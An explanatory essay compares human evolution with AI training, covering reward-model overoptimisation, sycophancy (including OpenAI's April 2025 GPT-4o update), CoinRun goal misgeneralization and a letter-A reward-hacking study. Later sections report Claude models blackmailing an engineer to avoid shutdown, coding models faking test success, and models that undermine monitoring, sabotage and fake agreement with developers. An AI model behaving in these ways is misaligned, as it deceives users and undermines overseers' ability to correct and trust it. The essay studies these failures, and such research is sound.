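Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks writers on AI have drawn the wrong lesson from evolution. Judged by the number of copies of their genes, humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical great ape species. He doesn't think it matters that individuals use condoms or ignore fitness, because most members of any species fail in some way and selection works through those failures. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has likewise argued that humans are a success by gene count.

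In Cannell's view, the failure that people fear from AI corresponds to extinction. If intelligence usually turned species away from reproduction, he would expect ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that stopped reproducing, and nobody has found any. He acknowledges that humans could only observe a history in which this had not happened to them. One critic added that intelligence may be rare, in which case there would be no ruins even if it usually had this effect.

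A more basic objection is that selection within a species favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the total grows. The commenter TekhneMakre imagined two genes. Gene A helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the opposite. When the environment can support only so many individuals, A spreads to everyone, even if this drives the species to extinction, and B disappears. By this standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are less fit than they could be, however many other humans there are.

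Cannell replied that species also compete with one another, and that humans do well by any reasonable version of the standard. His critic accused him of taking the outcome of the process and calling it the target. The critic is right on the narrower question, since most selection happens among genes within a species. But Cannell's point still holds against the claim that a mismatch between motives and fitness must soon lead to ruin, because humans have had such a mismatch for a long time and there are billions of them.

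However, the gene count is weak evidence of what people want, because it rises when deaths fall as well as when births rise. The world's population has kept growing since 1990 while the fertility rate has fallen by about a third. People fought disease because they wanted themselves and their children to live, and the gene count rose as a side effect.

The record also doesn't show which goal would survive a change in technology. One participant pointed out that human history so far fits equally well with selection for copies of DNA in physical cells, for DNA copies in either cells or accurate simulations, or for anything that works like DNA. If people one day moved their minds onto computers and stopped making cells, that would be a total failure by the first standard but possibly a triumph by the last.

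Cannell objected that this future has not arrived, and that it would be circular to argue that failure is likely by predicting it. This is a fair answer to someone who assumes the outcome, but a person can doubt that success will continue without predicting that it will stop, because past success did not test the new conditions. Cannell also said he hoped for "some decoupling" from reproduction eventually, since the alternative is to keep multiplying forever. His critic replied that wanting this already counts as misalignment with evolution.

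### Scoring the desires separately

Fitness may be the wrong standard for judging people if selection worked by giving them simpler desires. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment* (2026), the blogger dynomight therefore separates how well a set of desires stands in for fitness from how strongly modern people still pursue those desires. Dynomight takes seven desires from psychology and scores each from 0 (people now ignore it) to 10 (people pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did). The scores are subjective, and dynomight says outright that they are made up.

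| Desire | dynomight's score |
|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 |
| Safety from violence and accidents | 9 |
| Friends and family | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The average is 8.2, which dynomight finds remarkably high. Parenting scores 7 despite falling birth rates because people freeze eggs, go through fertility treatment and adopt at great expense. To avoid picking desires to fit modern behaviour, dynomight considers only lasting ones that were closely tied to reproduction in the past. Without this restriction, getting people to watch short videos on their phones could count as a success for evolution.

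dynomight sees two opposite conclusions in these numbers. Evolution may have failed at the first step, because people can satisfy all seven desires without having many children, and none of the seven gives them a reason to donate sperm or eggs. Or it may have done well, because the invention of birth control did not put an end to babies. There is also a dispute about the first conclusion. Someone could treat gamete donation as a rare exception and say that birth rates are falling mainly because people do not care enough about parenting, in which case the weak point is one of the desires and not the way they fit together.

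The average can't settle this because it weights every desire equally. A person who scores 0 on parenting and 10 on the other six desires averages 8.6, higher than dynomight's figure, but may leave no descendants. The separate scores are more useful because they draw attention to parenting and the conditions that affect it, such as upbringing. dynomight suspects that much of the remaining desire for children is taught by parents and communities, and sees no obvious equivalent that would keep an AI system's goals on course.

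## Chatbots optimised too hard for a learned measure of approval

Companies that train chatbots have much the same problem as Ev, the imaginary designer who wired sweetness to pleasure. They want helpful and accurate answers, but training requires a score for every answer within moments, and nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. So they usually collect human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person will read. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

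### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text and on examples of good answers. They give it a prompt, collect two answers, and ask a human rater which is better. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, usually another language model altered to produce a single number instead of text.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard mathematics. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

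1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

When two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters will choose A 73 per cent of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 88 per cent of the time if A scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions.

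Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest score, leaving the chatbot unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the training program changes the chatbot's settings after each batch of answers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Either way, people eventually receive answers unlike most of those the raters compared.

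### The 2022 experiments with a stand-in for human judgement

Researchers need a more trustworthy judgement of a chatbot's answers to tell when it has started to exploit its reward model, but human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a model in place of humans. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, whose scores they defined as the truth. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

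The researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had gone. They used the KL divergence, which compares the optimised chatbot with the starting model. For each answer the optimised chatbot gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, the distance *d*. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

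KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and *d* = √KL.

The logarithms here are natural ones. With *d* defined this way, a simple formula fitted the best-of-*n* results:

gold reward = *d*(*a* − *bd*).

The starting model scores zero. The number *a* sets how quickly the true reward first rises, and *b* sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both depend on the reward model. The following example uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

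| Distance *d* | KL divergence | Samples needed, *n* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), which is 2, and returns to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, which is 4. Picking the best of 22,000 answers does no more good than picking the best of six. But with these numbers, nobody would sample enough answers to lose the whole gain, so best-of-*n* would waste a lot of computing before it did worse than the starting model.

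Reinforcement learning typically moves a chatbot much further from its starting point. Its results fitted a different formula,

gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

with its own values of *a* and *b*. Because log *d* grows more slowly than *d*, the decline is more gradual. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Nor does an equal distance mean equal optimisation under the two methods, since a chatbot can change in ways that have nothing to do with reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of distance, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

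The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from that model, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

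### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model would make the gains from optimisation smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it wouldn't normally make the answers worse. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a better answer.

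Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range that the reward model learned from. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will then make answers longer than is helpful. As with the two rules for gulls' eggs, two reward models can give the same scores to every answer the raters saw but different scores to a ten-page reply to a simple question. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

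Optimising against an imperfect reward model does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimisation does no harm. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and others of methods that select among finished answers, in which the true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation finds.

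### What later experiments added

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplied one, using newer and larger models. A gold model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters learned from its choices. The team then collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and looked for the *n* that gave the highest gold reward.

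This peak rose roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. The team also proved, for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a bell curve, that the best possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and log *M*. Adding comparisons therefore soon helps little. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log *M*, which can raise the best possible gain by only about 41 per cent. This also implies that developers should let a chatbot move further from its starting point only as fast as log *M* grows, because beyond that they are mostly optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

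The slow growth is better established than the exact curve, because log *M* without the square root fitted the smallest proxies almost as well. The pattern held when the team used noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's own choices. The team has not yet tested the pattern with human raters or by training a chatbot.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods adjust the chatbot directly from the raters' comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also described these methods well, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that quality can begin to decline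 before training has completed one pass through the comparison data.

Over-optimisation also occurs when answers are scored against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained with medical rubrics and tested on a different set of medical questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, while the proxy score again rose steadily.

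### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two published accounts, it flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

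OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

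OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, with generally good results on its standard sets of test questions. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

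The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the company had just added to training. If users rate flattering answers highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

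The thumbs signal probably contributed, but this has not been proven. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The episode also differs from the 2022 experiments because OpenAI changed the mixture of signals, whereas Gao and colleagues optimised increasingly hard against a fixed proxy. If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was still reward hacking in the ordinary sense, because the model learned to earn thumbs-ups with agreeable answers when they were supposed to indicate good ones.

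### How approval comes to favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to agreement than to accuracy. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

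They then applied best-of-*n* sampling to answers from an ordinary chatbot. As *n* increased, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model tended to score agreement higher and fell on the others, making the chatbot more truthful there. Optimisation amplifies the reward model's bias, which can differ from question to question.

The reward model's bias also has less effect on a chatbot that is already confident of the facts and so rarely agrees with mistakes. Suppose optimisation doubles the odds that a chatbot agrees with a mistake rather than correcting it. A chatbot that started out agreeing 20 per cent of the time would then agree 33 per cent of the time, while one that started at 1 per cent would reach only about 2 per cent.

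The bias towards agreement could arise because raters find supportive answers more pleasant or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that it is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they have not tested this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a program that can detect such endorsement. They acknowledge that the detector would make mistakes, which optimisation could exploit.

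Even a reward model that predicted human approval perfectly would be an imperfect guide, because approval is itself a proxy for good advice. Gao and colleagues named this as the main limitation of their experiments, in which the labels were correct by definition. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far approval can differ from good advice. They found that 11 language models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often on average than human respondents did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

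The team then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic models more, and were more inclined to use them again. Reddit's verdicts are not a perfect standard either, since voters hear only one side. But a company would be unwise to train on high ratings that people give an answer because it excuses them.

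### Reward models and supernormal stimuli

A reward model can respond far too strongly to an extreme answer, as a gull does to a giant egg. The chatbot is more like the cuckoo chick that exploits its hosts. Optimisation finds exploits by searching for them, whereas the beetles came across their bottles by accident. Best-of-*n* sampling picks the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring answers more common, so an exploit that appears in one in ten thousand of the starting model's answers can become routine.

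The curves also measure different things. Gull chicks pecked less at the thickest rods, and this weaker response limits how far exaggeration can go. In the experiments with gold models, the reward model's response kept growing while the true value of the answers fell, so no similar limit protected the chatbot's users.

Unlike gulls, developers can compare the proxy with a better measure and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If developers cover a distance *d* in *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, the final gold reward should be *bd* log *k* higher than after a single run. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, a single run to *d* = 4 gains about 2.6, while four stages of length 1 gain 4. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Fresh comparisons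 also don't reduce the part of the error that acts like random noise.

Repairs can be slow, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT began overusing the word "goblin". After the release of GPT-5.1, the company's investigators noticed that ChatGPT's use of the word had risen by 175 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin".

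The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, yet the model also began mentioning the creatures more often in answers without those instructions. The reward was at fault in the Nerdy setting, but the habit's spread beyond it is closer to misgeneralization, although a preference for certain words is not really a goal. Developers then used some of the model's own outputs as training examples, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI eventually removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Developers had to add an instruction to the company's coding tool to suppress that model's mentions of goblins.

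Anyone could see that there were too many goblins, but flattery is harder to correct by retraining because people supply the new comparisons, and the people in Cheng's experiments preferred the flattering answers. Developers would need evidence besides the user's immediate approval, such as a factual answer key, the opinion of someone not involved in a quarrel the user describes, or how the user feels about the advice a month later.

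## CoinRun and later tests of goals learned under correct rewards

The CoinRun experiment is the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues used a video game in which a program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. The agent sees only the screen, starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

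When the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Counting coins would have made this look like a partial success, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored coins collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may mean only that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

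### What the coin agent learned

"Run to the end" is an observer's description of the agent, whose two parts had learned slightly different things. One part chose the moves, and the other, called the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the part choosing moves had learned to go right.

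Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for a particular place, or it was a "device" that turned each position into a move without aiming at anything. In a small grid world, they could calculate how likely the path was under each explanation. An agent that reliably went to the square where its target used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as an agent that went to the right square. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex settings, so they classified the CoinRun agent as pursuing a wrong goal based on its behavior.

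Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents ran past it to the end of the level much less often, and more variation helped further. Running past the coin earned nothing in those levels, so getting the coin and reaching the end no longer always earned the same reward.

Variation helps less when it leaves the proxy mostly intact. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Results improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also used cheese mazes and found that agents in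 unfamiliar levels kept enough skill to pursue the proxy, though the researchers had never used the proxy as a reward.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed its inventory. Status seeking may reduce human fertility in a similar way.

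### An agent that could see its score falling

Unlike the coin agent, an agent described by Shah and colleagues had a way to discover its mistake during the test, because its observations included its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining points for a correct sphere and losing them for a wrong one. In training, an expert partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

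The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as skilfully, avoiding every obstacle, while its score became increasingly negative. An agent that stood still would have scored higher. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it lowered the agent's score much less.

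This agent had all the information it needed to correct itself, but it kept copying, which had worked in training. A system can therefore see a reward without pursuing it.

### Which goal a system picks up

When several goals fit the rewards equally well, which one an agent learns depends on the biases of the network and the learning method, which are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents on pictures of mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

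Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each to find an object such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with another object. They then put two objects at a time in new mazes, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which one each agent reached first. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training, and some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before.

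The agents' choices were nonetheless orderly. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score and converted the difference between two scores into the probability that the agent would choose one object over the other, using the same formula as reward models. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

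The order of training also mattered, and reversing it could change an agent's final preferences considerably. After learning to seek a second object, agents still sought features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about the second object's new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black one might respond strongly to crosses but hardly at all to black.

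Brown and Young then wrote a simple model that tracks a few numbers through each stage of training. It predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. Goals learned under ambiguous rewards may therefore be predictable from training history, at least for small networks and coloured shapes.

### Language models and the letter A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran much the same experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn rewards either by solving the problems or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

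Some models had learned little more than to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 per cent accuracy to 31, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and chose A 94 per cent of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone does not explain the difference, since one of these Qwen models had 7 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the Llama model's 8 billion.

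In many cases the models worked out the correct number in writing and then chose A anyway, so they had not lost their mathematical ability. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, an AI judge found sound reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 66 per cent of answers, while a program that only looked for the correct final number detected the pattern in 19 per cent. Both figures are far higher than for the same model trained on shuffled options.

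The habit spread beyond mathematics. A small Qwen model chose A on 72 to 80 per cent of 50 questions from subjects such as biology and management, compared with 24 to 32 per cent after training on shuffled options. The researchers also gave it a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act in 84 per cent of samples when that act was option A, but never when it was option B. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model had acquired bad values. Swapping the options showed that the model was favouring option A rather than the harmful act, though the researchers tested this on only one prompt.

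The paper calls this reward hacking in its title and goal misgeneralization in its abstract. Reward hacking fits because choosing A earned full reward on the training questions while defeating the purpose of teaching mathematics. But the same policy scores badly on the shuffled questions, which points to misgeneralization under Ngo's test.

Mishra and colleagues then tried to repair the models with 200 more steps of training on shuffled answer options. Some recovered almost completely. Others improved on mathematics but not elsewhere, and two of the three runs of the small Qwen model still chose A on about 84 per cent of the general questions. A developer who checked only the mathematics could overestimate how well the repair had worked.

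Language models can also bring habits to a task from their earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in grid puzzles where it needed a key to open a door, which it handled reliably. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's route, even though it was now useless. They suggest that the model had already learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco's key collector, by contrast, had learned the value of keys from its reward.

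### Which values carried over in Claude

Companies that train chatbots want good behaviour to carry over to situations not covered in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well it did so in older versions of Anthropic's Claude model. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it had a goal, tools and an unethical way to succeed. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did.

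The team considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tool use. In the unfamiliar setting, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and to act as AIs in stories often do. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. CoinRun's agent learned its wrong goal from the rewarded training itself, whereas this model fell back on patterns it had learned earlier, while being trained to predict text.

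The researchers compared several kinds of extra training, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same | About 1% |
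| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The first kind of training had little effect, even though it closely resembled the test. Examples that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked much better. The advice examples resembled the test least, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the others.

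The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on near-copies of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can make the test less able to detect a problem. Similarly, a CoinRun developer who trained an agent on the test levels could no longer use a good score on them to predict how it would behave in other kinds of levels.

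In another experiment, the team trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. These models were at an earlier stage of training and had a higher initial rate of blackmail. The rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

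These results come mostly from Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and a few invented scenarios. The team doesn't fully understand why the best methods work and doesn't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

Seven months later, however, a colleague wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov's team had tried many datasets and highlighted the ones whose effects carried over unusually well. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. That would make a failure like the letter-A habit harder to diagnose, because Mishra and colleagues could tell lost ability from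 a bad habit only by reading what the models had written.

### The coin agent and people who use contraception

If natural selection is the training process, a couple using a condom resembles the CoinRun agent, because both continue a behaviour that no longer produces the rewarded outcome. But the agent met the new levels only after its training had ended, whereas the couple grew up in a world that already had condoms. The couple can also understand pregnancy and genetic fitness, while even the value estimates of the agent's critic did not depend on the coin.

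Moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels helped the agent only because the reward differed when the coin moved. Similar variety would not help within a human lifetime. Contraception is present in far more than 2 per cent of modern people's surroundings, but brain reward for sex seems to be about the same with or without a condom, so a person learns nothing about fitness from growing up with both.

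Quintin Pope, who had denied that ice cream was a case of misgeneralization, also made a broader objection, based on the fact that modern people are new learners. Distribution shift normally means that one trained system meets a new environment. Pope argued that in human history, a system learned in environment A, a fresh version learned in environment B, and the two turned out differently. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city dweller are separate training runs, so comparing them reveals little about what one trained network will do when its environment changes.

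The obvious reply is that selection trained the genome, which took shape in ancestral conditions, has changed relatively little since, and now operates in new ones. At the level of the genome, there is one trained product and a change of environment, which is what distribution shift requires.

Pope himself described a machine version of this, in which a program searches for a reward function. The program trains a batch of new models with one candidate, measures how well they do by some other standard, adjusts the reward function and repeats. If the resulting function rewards only things that happened to coincide with success in the original environment, models trained on it in a different environment may no longer succeed. Pope accepted that this happened to humans. He objected to treating it as a guide to ordinary AI training, which adjusts a network's behaviour directly, whereas the genome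 mostly sets how a newborn will learn.

The genome reply therefore preserves the claim that a shift occurred, but the example is now about a reward system that worked in one environment and trains new learners badly in another. This is weak evidence about finished networks, and CoinRun already provides direct evidence about them.

One participant in the debate thought that a chatbot in use is closer to the human case than Pope allowed. In this view, long training fixes the network's weights, as evolution fixed the genome, and each conversation is like a short lifetime in which the model learns from what it reads. Pope has argued that this kind of learning works mainly in situations similar to those in the model's training. If so, a model is less able to form new goals during a conversation than a person is during childhood.

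A learner can also change its own surroundings while it is still learning, which can make training hard to separate from use. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test. While it was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. People likewise invented the contraceptives and rich foods that now let them satisfy their desires without improving their fitness.

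Another critic told Pope that it didn't matter that human evolution had two levels. The critic argued that if the training data contain many proxies that fail elsewhere, and the learner has no special tendency to pick the right one, a bad result is likely whether the learner is a population or a network. CoinRun and the letter-A experiment show that one level of training is enough to produce such a result. In these experiments, models given the same rewards also differed greatly in what they learned, which supports Pope's view that networks are better evidence about networks than evolution is.

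The constitution experiments come close to testing Pope's expectation that AI systems, unlike people, will have a concept of the intended values while training is still shaping their goals. Among models that had read documents about the constitution, those that remembered it better also tended to give answers more in line with it and to blackmail less often. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

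## Coding models whose learned cheating spread to other behaviour

The CoinRun agent learned a wrong goal from accurate rewards. Models that learn to write code often get inaccurate rewards, because a program scores their work by running tests, and code can pass a test without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that models rewarded for cheating on tests went on to misbehave in situations unrelated to tests.

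Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had discovered it in models they trained to copy examples of insecure code. Those models also gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts when people asked them ordinary questions (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). MacDiarmid's team used reinforcement learning instead, so the models learned from answers they had written themselves.

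### From faulty tests to wider misconduct

The team trained its models in coding environments that Anthropic also uses for its commercial models. Golechha, Black and Bloom later rebuilt the experiment and described its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). A model could cheat on the tests in three ways, including ending the program before any test ran while reporting success. The model learned about these exploits from its instructions in one version of the experiment, and from earlier training on invented documents in another.

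The researchers then gave the models six tests unrelated to the coding tasks, including questions about the models' goals and scenarios in which a model could undermine monitoring or frame a colleague. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the misconduct was strong and consistent, and included sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and faked agreement with the developers' aims.

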